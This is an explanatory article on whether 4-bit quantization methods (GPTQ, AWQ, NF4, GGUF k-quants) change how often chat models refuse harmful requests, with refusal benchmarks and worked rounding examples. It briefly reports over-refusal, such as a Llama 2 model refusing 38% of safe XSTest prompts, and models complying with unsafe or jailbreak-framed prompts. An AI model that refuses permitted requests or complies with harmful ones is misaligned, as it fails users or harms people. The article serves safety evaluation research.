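# GPTQ, AWQ, NF4 and GGUF k-quants: does the quantization method change how often a language model refuses?

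## Refusal, rounding to four bits, and what is being compared

Quantization is the practice of storing a neural network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer bits than the original. Developers of open-weight chat models usually publish 16-bit weights. A model with 7 billion of these takes up about 14 gigabytes, which is too much for many laptops and nearly all phones. A 4-bit copy takes up roughly a quarter of that. So people who run a chat model on their own machine usually run a 4-bit copy, often one that a third party made with a single command, as Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* Someone has usually checked that the copy is still capable, but most users take it on trust that it still refuses the same requests.

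GPTQ, AWQ, bitsandbytes NF4 and the GGUF k-quants are four widely used ways to make such a copy. All four can produce a file labeled "4-bit", but they compute the numbers in that file in quite different ways.

### Where refusal comes from

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. That objective does not favour refusing requests. Developers add refusal afterwards, in a stage called alignment or safety training. This stage combines instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good replies, and preference optimization, which trains the model towards the kind of reply that raters preferred. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for a racist tweet. Most aligned models apologise and say they cannot help.

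Even before quantization, a skilled model can fail to refuse unsafe prompts. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) report in *XSTest* that an early version of GPT-4 gave helpful answers to unsafe prompts, so OpenAI had to train later versions to refuse them. They also tested the first instruction-tuned Mistral 7B model, which followed instructions well and complied with even their most unsafe prompts.

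A 4-bit copy can answer general questions about as well as its original and still refuse less. Rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, and the usual checks measure only whether the copy still writes good text. Refusal may also be more fragile than text quality, because it depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. A small change in the odds of the first word can turn a refusal into an answer, and a summarization test would not detect it. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for such cases among 51 pairings of a model with a storage format. In nine of them, text quality stayed within 2 percentage points of the baseline or improved, while refusal fell by 12 to 68 points. One was a GPTQ copy of Microsoft's phi-2, whose BERTScore, a measure of how closely a text matches a reference answer, rose by 3 points while its refusal rate fell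 by 55.

### Rounding a group of weights

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, define post-training quantization as quantizing a finished model without any additional training. All four methods here fit that definition, and they quantize only the weights. The activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while it reads a prompt, stay at higher precision.

The simplest method is round-to-nearest. Four bits can distinguish sixteen values, for instance the whole numbers from −8 to 7, and these are the codes. The software takes a group of neighbouring weights and picks one scale for all of them, large enough that the biggest weight in the group still fits. It then divides each weight by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number, and stores the codes together with the scale. To use the weights again, it multiplies each code by the scale. For a weight *w* and a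 scale *s*:

code *q* = round(*w* / *s*), restored weight *ŵ* = *s* × *q*, rounding error = *ŵ* − *w*

Take a group of four weights with a scale of 0.10:

| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Code | Restored weight | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.03 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

No error here can exceed 0.05, half the scale. But the largest weight sets the scale, so a larger one can increase the rounding errors of the weights grouped with it. If the first weight were 1.40, the scale would be 0.20. Then −0.33 would become −0.40 and 0.12 would become 0.20, with errors of −0.07 and +0.08. Kaya measured the errors in two real 3-billion-parameter models under round-to-nearest with groups of 64, and in the typical weight matrix the error was about 9% of the size of the weights.

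Three terms describe how much space a format takes. *Bit width* is the nominal number of bits in each stored code, 4 in this example. *Group size* is the number of neighbouring weights that share one scale. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) uses GPTQ copies with groups of 64, 128 and 256, and AWQ copies with groups of 128. Smaller groups limit the damage from one large weight but require more scales. *Bits per weight* is the average number of bits per weight after counting the scales, any offsets (a second number per group, which lets the sixteen levels cover a range that is not centred on zero) and any layers that the format keeps at higher precision. In Kaya's 4-bit builds, groups of 64 came to 4.50 bits per weight and groups of 32 to 5.00.

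Round-to-nearest uses no data, so it treats an error of 0.04 as equally bad wherever it falls. The four methods each depart from it somewhere:

- GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts those still to come so that they offset the error already made, with calibration data (sample text run through the model) to show which errors matter.
- AWQ uses calibration data only to find the channels of weights that meet large activations, and it scales those channels up before ordinary rounding so that they lose less.
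- NF4, a loading option in the bitsandbytes library, needs no calibration data and replaces the evenly spaced levels with sixteen uneven ones that crowd together near zero, where most weights lie.
- The k-quants of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, which stores them in GGUF files, compress the scales as well as the weights and give some parts of the model more bits than others.

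### The prompts

Researchers measure refusal by sending a model a fixed set of prompts and counting how many it declines. Four sets appear repeatedly in work on quantized models, and a result on one may not hold on another.

AdvBench consists of 520 short, direct harmful instructions, all phrased as commands, according to Xie and colleagues. It measures the easiest kind of refusal, since nothing in the prompts hides what the user wants. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) chose it for *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* partly because its directness suits very small models and partly because earlier quantization studies had used it.

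SORRY-Bench is broader, with 440 instructions, ten for each of 44 topics. Xie and colleagues collected them after finding that older sets leaned heavily towards a few topics and covered self-harm less than a third as much as fraud. Developers disagree about some of the topics. For example, Gemini-1.5-flash was the only model tested that consistently refused to give legal advice. A model that complies with a fair number of SORRY-Bench prompts may therefore be doing what its developer intended, which is another reason to look at changes in scores rather than raw scores. The benchmark counts a reply as compliance if it contains substantial content that helps with the unsafe request, even if it starts with an apology. A reply that says "Sure" but then offers nothing useful does not count.

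WildJailbreak tests whether models refuse harmful requests written with jailbreak tactics, the framings real users have tried in order to get models to comply. At 16 bits, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 6.4% of the plain harmful requests in one of Kaya's tests and with 45.0% of the WildJailbreak prompts in another. The framing does not account for the whole gap, because the underlying requests also differ and some of the jailbreak prompts are mild. The set also includes 210 benign requests in the same jailbreak style.

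XSTest mainly measures how often a model refuses safe prompts. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe prompts for comparison.

### Comparing a copy with its original

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the compliance rate is the share that it carries out in whole or part. Judging the effect of quantization requires retained refusal, which is the quantized copy's refusal rate compared with its original's on the same prompts. For example, a copy that refuses 80% of AdvBench has lost only 2 percentage points if its original refused 82%, but 18 points if its original refused 98%.

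Using the same prompts for both models also shows which individual answers changed. Abbas and colleagues compared an NF4 copy of Google's Gemma-3-1B with the 16-bit original on all 520 AdvBench prompts. The outcome changed on 17.7% of them, or 92 prompts. The original refused 62 of these and the copy refused the other 30, so the copy refused 32 fewer prompts overall, a drop of 6.2 percentage points.

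The net change matters most because individual answers flip very easily. A slight change at an early token can tip a borderline reply either way. Kaya tested an 8-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B, which is about as close to the original as a quantized copy gets. When the test forced the opening words of each reply, the label still changed on 10.1% of the prompts, but the overall rate moved by only 1.2 points, too little to distinguish from no change. Both studies therefore use McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts where the two versions differ and checks whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by more than chance would explain. These comparisons depend on correct labels, but the labels come from keyword lists or a judge (a language model that labels each reply), and both make mistakes.

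A fall in compliance is not always an improvement. Röttger and colleagues observe that a model that refused every prompt would be harmless but useless. Some released models do refuse many safe prompts. With its original system prompt, Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe XSTest prompts and partly refused another 21.6%.

Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer WildJailbreak prompts than the original, but it also refused more of the benign requests written in jailbreak style (15.2% against 9.5%). This suggests that the 4-bit model had become warier of a style of writing but no better at recognising harm. Without the benign prompts, nobody could have told the difference, and the 4-bit model would have looked safer. The comparison on benign requests was exploratory, however, and rests on 210 prompts.

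### Same model, same bits, different method

Most studies of quantization and safety compare a quantized model with its original, or a 4-bit version with a 2-bit one. These comparisons show whether quantization matters and how far the bit width can be reduced, but they don't help a user who has already settled on 4 bits choose between the AWQ file and the k-quant. Answering that question requires changing only the method while keeping the model, nominal bit width and prompts the same.

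Agnihotri and colleagues made this kind of comparison on SORRY-Bench, between AWQ and a plain 4-bit integer format. Their 16-bit Qwen3-4B complied with 14.67% of 300 prompts, the AWQ copy with 11.00% and the plain copy with 19.00%. The two copies were therefore 8 points apart despite having the same nominal bit width, although the difference between the AWQ copy and the original was 11 prompts, which could easily be noise. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B complied with 56.67% at 16 bits, 60.22% with AWQ and 77.56% in the plain format. The last figure should be treated with caution because 42% of the plain copy's replies had degenerated into repetition.

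Researchers have drawn three conclusions from results like these. One is that the format determines how much refusal changes. In Kadadekar's audit, AWQ and GPTQ copies changed the judged refusal rate by as much as 57 and 51 points respectively, while Q4_K_M, the common 4-bit k-quant, never changed it by more than 3. Another is that no method is safest on every model, so a ranking from one model may not hold for the next. The third is Kaya's, who argues that each build (one quantized copy made with a particular tool and settings) has its own pattern of rounding error, and that this pattern pushes refusal up or down whatever the method is called.

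## How GPTQ and AWQ choose four-bit values

The choice between GPTQ and AWQ can affect refusal only if the two methods store different numbers. They can do so even when both use 4-bit codes and the same group size. Both use ordinary rounding, but they change the weights differently beforehand.

### How GPTQ spreads its errors

Most of a language model's weights sit in linear layers. A linear layer takes a list of input numbers and multiplies it by a matrix of weights. Each column of the matrix belongs to one input channel, and each row produces one output number. Round-to-nearest keeps every weight as close as possible to its original value. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, try to keep the layer's output close to its original value instead. They run sample text through the model, record the inputs *X* that reach the layer, and look for the quantized matrix *Ŵ* that minimizes

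‖*WX* − *ŴX*‖²

This is the squared difference between the original outputs and the quantized ones, summed over every output and every token of the sample text.

The two goals differ because errors in the output can cancel. If two inputs usually rise and fall together, a slightly too small weight on one does little harm as long as the weight on the other is slightly too large. Round-to-nearest can't use this because it rounds each weight separately.

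GPTQ measures the inputs with a matrix, *H* = 2*XX*ᵀ, that has one row and one column for each input channel. The diagonal entries show how large each input tends to be, and the off-diagonal entries show how strongly two inputs vary together. *H* is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the objective. It depends only on the inputs, so all the rows of the weight matrix can share it.

The algorithm then goes through the matrix column by column:

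1. It rounds every weight in the current column to the nearest allowed value.
2. It works out the error this leaves in each row.
3. It adjusts the weights in the columns it has not yet rounded, so that they offset as much of that error as they can.
4. It fixes the rounded column and moves on to the next.

When GPTQ has just rounded weight *i*, it changes a later weight *j* in the same row as follows:

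new *w*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ − (*w*ᵢ − *ŵ*ᵢ) × [*H*⁻¹]ᵢⱼ / [*H*⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

Here *H* covers only the current column and those after it. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the off-diagonal entries of *H* are zero, so GPTQ does not adjust the later columns and produces the same codes as round-to-nearest on the same grid.

GPTQ also accounts for errors from earlier layers. It quantizes one block of layers at a time and runs the sample text through the quantized block before starting on the next, so it fits each later block to the inputs that block will receive in the quantized model. Frantar and colleagues found that this noticeably improved the results with almost no extra computation.

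### A case with two weights

Suppose two weights are 0.04 and 0.12 and the scale is 0.10, so the allowed values are 0, 0.10, 0.20 and so on. Each weight's input is always +1 or −1, and the two inputs have the same sign nine times in ten, so their correlation is 0.8.

Round-to-nearest turns the weights 0.04 and 0.12 into 0 and 0.10. GPTQ also rounds 0.04 to 0, but that leaves the first weight 0.04 too small, so GPTQ raises the second by 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032, from 0.12 to 0.152. The nearest allowed value is now 0.20.

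| Method | Restored weights | Squared weight error | Output error, inputs agree | Output error, inputs differ | Mean squared output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 0 and 0.10 | 0.0020 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00328 |
| GPTQ, starting with 0.04 | 0 and 0.20 | 0.0080 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.00288 |
| GPTQ, starting with 0.12 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.0040 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.00208 |

GPTQ has raised the squared weight error fourfold but reduced the overall output error by about 12%. All of that reduction comes from cases where the inputs agree, for which the output error falls from 0.06 to 0.04. When the inputs differ, it rises from 0.02 to 0.12. This still improves the objective because the inputs differ in only a tenth of the sample.

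The second weight only narrowly crossed the rounding threshold. With a correlation below 0.75, it would have stayed under 0.15 and GPTQ would have rounded it to 0.10. Different sample text can change the correlation and so produce a different code for the same weight.

Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of LLM Quantization*, explain why this weight-by-weight procedure works as well as it does. Finding the best codes for a row is a case of the closest vector problem, which is to find the point in a regular grid nearest to a target. Here, correlations between the inputs skew the grid. No fast method is known for solving this problem exactly on large grids. Chen and colleagues prove that GPTQ, run from the last column to the first, is identical to an approximate method László Babai published in 1986. Birnick (2025), in *The Lattice Geometry of Neural Network Quantization*,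 gives a short proof of the same equivalence.

The proof gives an upper bound on GPTQ's output error. Each column contributes a quarter of its squared scale, multiplied by the share of its input's variation that later columns' inputs cannot predict. In the two-weight case, the second input predicts 64% of the first input's variation, so the first column's factor is 0.36. The second column has none after it, so its factor is 1. The bound is therefore ¼ × 0.10² × (0.36 + 1) = 0.0034. Round-to-nearest could reach 0.0090 on the same pair if both weights lay halfway between two allowed values and were rounded in the same direction. GPTQ therefore helps most when plain rounding would produce many errors in the same direction, and much less in a case like the one in the table.

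The ceiling holds only if GPTQ can use any whole number as a code, but a 4-bit file has just sixteen codes. When compensation pushes a weight past the end of the range, GPTQ clips it, giving it the last available code, and the resulting error can be large.

### Column order, damping and the Cholesky form

In the last row of the table, GPTQ starts with the 0.12 weight and rounds it to 0.10. It then raises the other weight from 0.04 to 0.056 and rounds that up to 0.10. The output error is 0.00208, the lowest possible for any pair of codes here. The order in which GPTQ processes the columns therefore affects the error, and the default order, from first to last, can miss the best pair.

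GPTQ's predecessor, Optimal Brain Quantization, quantized the weights in each row one at a time, always taking the one that would add the least error. Because the order differed between rows, each row needed its own inverse matrix, which made the method far too slow for large models. Frantar and colleagues found that using the same fixed order for all rows worked almost as well, especially in large layers. They suggest that this is because the least-error order leaves the weights that add the most error until the end, when few unquantized weights remain to compensate for them. With a fixed order, all rows in a layer can share one sequence of inverse matrices, and GPTQ quantized a model with 175 billion weights in about four hours on one GPU.

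The order in which GPTQ quantizes columns matters more for some models than for others. The code accompanying IST-DASLab's *GPTQ* (2022) later gained an option called activation ordering, which quantizes the columns with the largest inputs first, while many other weights can still be adjusted to compensate for the errors. The developers added it along with a second option that quantizes the layers inside each block one after another. They measured the effect by perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The original LLaMA-7B scored 5.68, and its 4-bit round-to-nearest copy scored 6.29. The plain GPTQ copy scored 7.15, worse than simple rounding, and the two options together reduced that to 6.09.

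Activation ordering is only a rule of thumb. It uses the diagonal of *H*, so it would not have helped in the two-weight case, where both inputs are the same size. Chen and colleagues note that finding the best order is computationally intractable. They tried a more careful ordering, which lowered the theoretical error but improved accuracy only modestly.

GPTQ needs the inverse of *H*, and computing it can introduce large numerical errors when some inputs are nearly copies of others. Frantar and colleagues therefore add 1% of the average diagonal value to every diagonal entry, a step called damping. Damping also slightly reduces the compensation. In the two-weight case, 1% damping moves the second weight to 0.1517 instead of 0.152, and the code stays the same. Damping of 10% would move it only to 0.149, and GPTQ would round it to 0.10.

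GPTQ originally updated the inverse after each column. In larger models, small numerical errors built up despite damping, until some updates pushed weights in the wrong direction. In models of more than a few billion weights, this almost certainly ruined at least a few layers. Each step needs only one row of the current inverse, from the diagonal onwards, so GPTQ now computes all of those rows at the start. It does this with a Cholesky decomposition, which writes a matrix as the product of a triangular matrix and its mirror image.

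GPTQ also handles columns in blocks of 128, updating the rest of the matrix only after it finishes a block. This block size affects the speed of quantization but not the codes. It is easy to confuse with a group size of 128, which does affect the codes.

### Why AWQ looks at the inputs

AWQ takes into account that a weight's rounding error changes the output in proportion to the input the weight is multiplied by. An error of 0.04 shifts the output by 0.4 if the input is 10, but by only 0.004 if the input is 0.1.

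Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, tested how much this matters with OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta. They rounded it to 3 bits, where the damage is easier to see than at 4, and its perplexity rose from 10.86 to 23.54. They then kept 1% of the channels at 16 bits and rounded the rest. Perplexity fell to 11.39 when they kept the channels with the largest average inputs, but only to 22.37 when they kept those with the largest weights, and it was 24.23 with randomly chosen channels. So most of the damage came from rounding a small set of channels, which could not be identified from the weights alone.

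A file that mixes 3-bit and 16-bit channels is awkward for hardware to process. AWQ gets a similar effect with uniform codes by multiplying the important weights by some number *s* before rounding and dividing the matching inputs by *s* afterwards:

*wx* becomes *Q*(*w* × *s*) × (*x* / *s*)

where *Q* stands for rounding. Without rounding, the two operations would cancel and leave the layer unchanged. With rounding, the multiplied weight lands somewhere between two allowed values as before, and its average error is still about a quarter of the scale. But the division then shrinks that error by a factor of *s*. The software can usually merge the division into the operation before the layer, so the finished model does no extra work.

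The catch is the shared scale, which grows for the whole group if multiplication creates a new largest weight. Writing Δ for the old scale and Δ′ for the new one, the expected error on the multiplied weight changes by a factor of

(Δ′ / Δ) × (1 / *s*)

### When doubling a weight halves its error

In the earlier group of four weights, 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04, the 0.70 sets a scale of 0.10. If −0.33 is multiplied by a large input and AWQ doubles it to −0.66, the scale stays at 0.10 because the doubled weight is still smaller in size than 0.70. The doubled weight rounds to −0.70, and halving it again gives −0.35, so its error is 0.02 instead of 0.03. Doubling halves the largest possible error, from 0.05 to 0.025, and the average error over many such weights. The error on this particular weight didn't halve exactly because it depends on where the weight falls between two allowed values. The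 other three weights are unaffected.

Now suppose the weight that needs protection is 0.70. Doubling it gives 1.40, and the scale has to double to 0.20. The factor is 2 × ½ = 1, so doubling doesn't protect the weight, and the other three weights are rounded on a grid twice as coarse.

A larger multiplier can also increase the error on the other weights. Multiplying −0.33 by 4 gives −1.32, which exceeds 0.70 in magnitude and raises the scale to about 0.19. The largest possible error on that weight falls only from 0.025 to 0.024, while for the others it nearly doubles, from 0.05 to 0.094.

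Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they multiplied the most important 1% of channels in the 3-bit OPT-6.7B:

| Multiplier | Groups whose scale changed | Average error on the protected channels, relative to no multiplier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain rounding) | 0% | 1.00 | 23.54 |
| 1.5 | 4.4% | 0.68 | 12.48 |
| 2 | 8.2% | 0.52 | 11.92 |
| 4 | 21.2% | 0.30 | 12.36 |

Doubling the weights in the protected channels nearly halved their quantization error, because the scale stayed the same in more than nine groups out of ten. Quadrupling them reduced that error further, but it increased the error in the other channels enough to make the model worse overall than doubling did.

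### The search over α, and clipping

AWQ has to choose a multiplier for every channel, and a large layer has thousands of channels. Rounding moves in jumps, so the usual methods for optimizing many numbers at once don't apply directly, and Lin and colleagues found that workarounds converged unreliably. They therefore tie all the multipliers to a single number, α:

*s* = (average size of the channel's input)^α

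With α = 0, every multiplier is 1, and AWQ reduces to plain rounding. With α = 1, each multiplier equals the average size of its channel's input. With α = 0.5, a channel whose input averages 16 gets a multiplier of 4, and one whose input averages 1 gets a multiplier of 1. AWQ tries a grid of 20 values of α from 0 to 1, quantizes the layer with each, and keeps the one that changes the layer's output on the sample text the least.

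So AWQ scores its candidates on much the same quantity as GPTQ, but has far fewer ways to reduce it. It cannot shift one weight to make up for an error in another. In the earlier two-weight case, both inputs have an average size of 1, so every α gives a multiplier of 1, and this step leaves the codes at 0 and 0.10, as round-to-nearest does. Lin and colleagues consider this restriction an advantage because it makes AWQ less likely to overfit its sample text.

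After choosing the multipliers, AWQ also tries clipping the largest weights in each group. It narrows the range slightly, so weights that would fall outside it get the last available code. This increases the error on those weights, but the smaller scale generally reduces rounding error on the rest of the group. AWQ searches for the range with the smallest squared error overall.

AWQ and GPTQ can be used together because AWQ changes the weights before rounding and GPTQ changes how the rounding proceeds. Lin and colleagues combined them at 2 bits and lowered the perplexity of a 2.7-billion-weight OPT model to 25.70, from 28.15 with GPTQ alone.

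### The usual settings

A group size of 128 has become common for both methods. Lin and colleagues used it throughout, but Frantar and colleagues ran most of their tests with a single scale for each row, with groups as an option. The choice affects how much GPTQ improves on round-to-nearest. With one scale per row, the largest OPT model had a perplexity of 10.54 after 4-bit round-to-nearest and 8.37 after GPTQ, against 8.34 for the original. With groups of 128, round-to-nearest causes less error, so there is less for GPTQ to correct. For Llama-2-7B, Lin and colleagues report perplexities of 5.47 for the original, 5.73 for round-to-nearest, 5.63 for GPTQ with activation ordering and 5.60 for AWQ.

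Frantar and colleagues calibrated on 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each from C4, a collection of web text. Lin and colleagues used a small sample from the Pile, another general text collection. Both teams chose general text to avoid tuning the quantized model to a particular task.

GPTQ and AWQ don't necessarily quantize the whole model. With GPTQ, Frantar and colleagues kept the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers, and the output layer, which turns numbers into token probabilities, at 16 bits. Like GPTQ, AWQ quantizes linear layers, and when Lin and colleagues applied it to a model that handles images and text, they quantized only the language part.

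Software packages differ in the remaining settings, especially for GPTQ, so two files labelled "GPTQ, 4-bit, group size 128" may come from noticeably different procedures. Qwen's documentation gives an example for AutoGPTQ, a package for quantizing models with GPTQ, that uses groups of 128, damping of 1% and no activation ordering. According to a comment in the example, leaving ordering off makes the model much faster to run but slightly worsens perplexity. A sample recipe from vLLM, a program for serving models, also leaves ordering off but sets damping at 0.1%. LLM Compressor, a newer quantization library, turns ordering on by default, in a "static" form that avoids the slowdown by fixing the scales in advance. AutoGPTQ's developers have discontinued it and direct users to a successor, GPTQModel.

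Such details can decide which method looks better. Lin and colleagues found AWQ ahead of GPTQ on perplexity for every LLaMA and Llama-2 model they tried. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, compared the two at 4 bits on Llama-3.1 and found them nearly level on academic tests, with AWQ ahead by 0.23 points on the 8-billion-weight model. But on a set of chat and coding tasks, GPTQ scored 52.3 and AWQ 49.4, against 53.7 for the original model. They gave three reasons for the reversal: they had chosen GPTQ's clipping range to minimize squared error, where the earlier comparison had fitted it to the largest weight; they had used better calibration text than C4; and they had included more realistic tasks. Both groups had a connection to the method that did better in their comparison, since Lin and colleagues developed AWQ and Dan Alistarh, a co-author of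 the GPTQ paper, also worked on the later comparison. Still, the explanation about settings is plausible, and it means that rankings of GPTQ and AWQ partly reflect how well each was tuned.

### What the objectives leave out

Both methods choose four-bit values that keep each layer's outputs on the sample text close to the original model's. GPTQ does this by letting errors cancel between correlated inputs, and AWQ by protecting the channels with the largest inputs. Neither objective includes a term for refusal or any other property of the model's replies, so an error that would turn "I can't" into "Sure" counts the same as an equally large error that swaps one harmless synonym for another.

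This doesn't necessarily cause harm. If every layer's output stayed close to the original on every input, the copy would refuse the same requests. But both methods measure closeness only on the sample. In the two-weight case, GPTQ lowered its average error while making the error on the rare kind of input six times as large. If harmful requests produced layer inputs that are rare in web text, GPTQ could lower its average error in the same way and still disturb the refusals. AWQ could give too little protection to a channel whose activations are small on ordinary text but which matters for refusing. The mathematics of the two algorithms doesn't show how often these failures happen in a real model, or which method they affect more.

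The original tests couldn't have detected a change in how often a model refuses either. Lin and colleagues tested AWQ at 3 bits on Vicuna, a chat model, but they had GPT-4 compare the quality of its answers with the original model's on 80 sample questions. Frantar and colleagues tested GPTQ mainly with perplexity and standard accuracy tests. In their ethics statement, they acknowledge that they looked only at such "leading accuracy" measures, and they call for a thorough study of how compression affects secondary measures, particularly bias.

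## How bitsandbytes NF4 and GGUF k-quants choose four-bit values

GPTQ and AWQ need sample text to choose codes. NF4 and the k-quants in their default form use only the weights, so they can't favour those that are multiplied by large inputs. *LQ-LoRA* (2023) points out that plain round-to-nearest has proved difficult at 4 bits and below, and that most recent methods therefore use calibration samples. NF4 and the k-quants instead improve on plain rounding by fitting the allowed values more closely to the weights.

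### Sixteen levels from a normal curve

A trained model's weights roughly follow a normal distribution, with most of them close to zero. McCormick (2024) plotted one matrix from Mistral-7B and found a bell curve centred on zero, with values from −0.0674 to 0.0698. On such a matrix, an evenly spaced grid places several of its sixteen levels in the outer parts of the range, where there are few weights to round.

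Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, designed NF4, short for 4-bit NormalFloat, so that each level would serve about the same number of weights. They started from the quantiles of a normal distribution, which are the points that cut the curve into slices of equal probability. They put a level midway between each pair of neighbouring quantiles and rescaled the levels to run from −1 to 1. A symmetric set of sixteen has no level at exactly zero, and they wanted one so that zeros in the matrix would survive without error. They therefore built the negative and positive sides separately, with one more level on the positive side. To three decimals, the result is:

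−1, −0.696, −0.525, −0.395, −0.284, −0.185, −0.091, 0, 0.080, 0.161, 0.246, 0.338, 0.441, 0.563, 0.723, 1

These levels are the same for every model. The bitsandbytes library flattens each weight matrix and splits it into blocks of 64 weights. It divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its block and stores the index of the nearest level. To restore a weight, it looks up the level and multiplies it by the block's largest absolute value.

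NF4's design depends on the weights being close to normally distributed. Dettmers and colleagues checked this on LLaMA-7B and found that 7.5% of units failed a statistical test for normality, when about 5% would fail by chance even if all were perfectly normal. The assumption therefore seems to hold for nearly all of that model, with some exceptions that may come from unusually large weights.

The QLoRA paper calls NF4 "information-theoretically optimal" for normally distributed data, but this means only that NF4 uses all sixteen codes equally often, not that it gives the smallest rounding error. The codes are used only approximately equally, because NF4 has the same levels for every block size, while the distribution of scaled weights changes. A larger block tends to contain a larger maximum, so dividing by it pushes the other weights closer to zero.

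### The example weights on NF4 levels

The four weights from the earlier example, 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04, can stand in for a block. The largest is 0.70, so NF4 divides all of them by 0.70:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.70 | Nearest NF4 level | Restored weight | NF4 error | Error on the even grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.33 | −0.471 | −0.525 | −0.368 | −0.038 | +0.03 |
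| 0.12 | 0.171 | 0.161 | 0.113 | −0.007 | −0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.056 | +0.016 | −0.04 |

NF4 is more accurate than the even grid on the two small weights and slightly less accurate on −0.33. Its squared errors add up to 0.0017, compared with 0.0029 for the even grid. The even grid rounded 0.04 to zero, while NF4 rounds it to a nearby nonzero level.

This improvement comes with less precision for larger weights. NF4's levels are closer together than the even ones for weights up to a little over half the block's maximum, which covers about four-fifths of the weights in a normally distributed block of 64, but the gaps widen quickly beyond that. A weight of −0.59 in the same block would become −0.60 on the even grid, an error of 0.01. NF4 has no level between −0.696 and −1 times the block's maximum, so it would restore the weight as −0.49, an error of about 0.10. The error also depends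 on the sign, because NF4's positive and negative levels differ: +0.33 would have an error of about 0.02, roughly half that of −0.33.

Whether this trade helps depends on how many weights lie in the outer region and how much they affect the output. Dettmers and colleagues tested several 4-bit formats on models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. Average perplexity on web text was 34.34 with evenly spaced integers, 31.07 and 29.48 with two 4-bit floating-point formats, and 27.41 with NF4. The smallest models usually have the highest perplexities, so they weigh heavily in the average, and the size of the gap is a poor guide to any one chat model. NF4 also scored higher than the 4-bit floating-point formats in the same researchers' accuracy tests.

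### Rounding the scales as well

Every block of 64 weights needs its own scale. If bitsandbytes stores the scale as a 32-bit number, it adds 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight. Double quantization reduces this by rounding the scales too. Since the scales are all positive, it first subtracts their mean to centre them on zero. It then stores them as 8-bit numbers, in groups of 256 that each share one 32-bit constant. The extra storage becomes:

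8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight

That saves 0.373 bits per weight, or about 3 gigabytes in a model with 65 billion weights.

An error in a scale changes every weight in the block by the same proportion. If the scale in the example were 1% too high, the largest weight would become 0.707 instead of exactly 0.70. Storing the scale in eight bits keeps such errors small, and Dettmers and colleagues found no loss of performance from this second rounding.

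### Plain NF4 loading and QLoRA

A user who wants an NF4 copy usually downloads the 16-bit weights and lets bitsandbytes round them while the model loads. The example code in Hugging Face's *4-bit quantization* rounds a layer's weights when it moves the layer to the GPU. When the model runs, bitsandbytes converts each NF4 matrix back to 16 bits and does the multiplication at that precision.

According to the same documentation, the basic 4-bit layer in bitsandbytes uses FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, unless the user asks for NF4, and it applies double quantization unless the user turns it off. Hugging Face's *Bitsandbytes documentation* presents both NF4 and double quantization as optional when loading a model. A study that reports only "bitsandbytes 4-bit" therefore doesn't specify which sixteen levels it tested. Hugging Face also says that the choice between FP4 and NF4 doesn't have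 a huge effect on performance when a model is only answering prompts, though the perplexity results above suggest a larger effect.

NF4 is also easy to confuse with QLoRA, the method that the paper introduced it for. QLoRA is a way to fine-tune a model, that is, to train it further. It loads the model in NF4, freezes those weights, and trains small added matrices called low-rank adapters at 16 bits. For a layer with inputs *X*, the output becomes

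*ŴX* + *c* × *BAX*

where *Ŵ* is the restored NF4 matrix, *A* and *B* are the two thin adapter matrices, and *c* is a fixed multiplier. Plain NF4 loading gives only the first term.

This difference matters for refusal because the adapters learn from new data. If a QLoRA model refuses less than the original model, the cause could be the rounding, the new training data or both. Training can also compensate for rounding errors. Dettmers and colleagues found that 4-bit models with trained adapters matched 16-bit fine-tuning on standard tests, but we can't infer from this how closely a plain NF4 copy matches the original model.

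### Super-blocks and sub-blocks

GGUF is a file format that can hold weights quantized in several ways. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) sort these into three families: older formats that round directly, k-quants that search for good scales, and i-quants that fit the values to calibration data. They also wrote out the k-quant algorithm in full, which as far as they knew nobody had done outside the source code. The k-quant design comes from llama.cpp's *ggml : add SOTA 2,3,4,5,6 bit k-quantizations*, a code change that credits Iwan Kawrakow and Georgi Gerganov. The number in each type's name is its bit width, so Q4_K has 4-bit codes.

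Q4_K divides the weights into super-blocks of 256 and each super-block into eight sub-blocks of 32. Every sub-block has its own scale and its own minimum, and the codes run from 0 to 15:

restored weight *ŵ* = scale × *q* + minimum

NF4's levels always reach equally far on both sides of zero, even if the weights in a block don't. Q4_K stores a minimum for each sub-block, so its sixteen values can run from near the lowest weight to near the highest. Its smaller groups also help, because an unusually large weight spreads the values further apart for only 31 other weights instead of 63.

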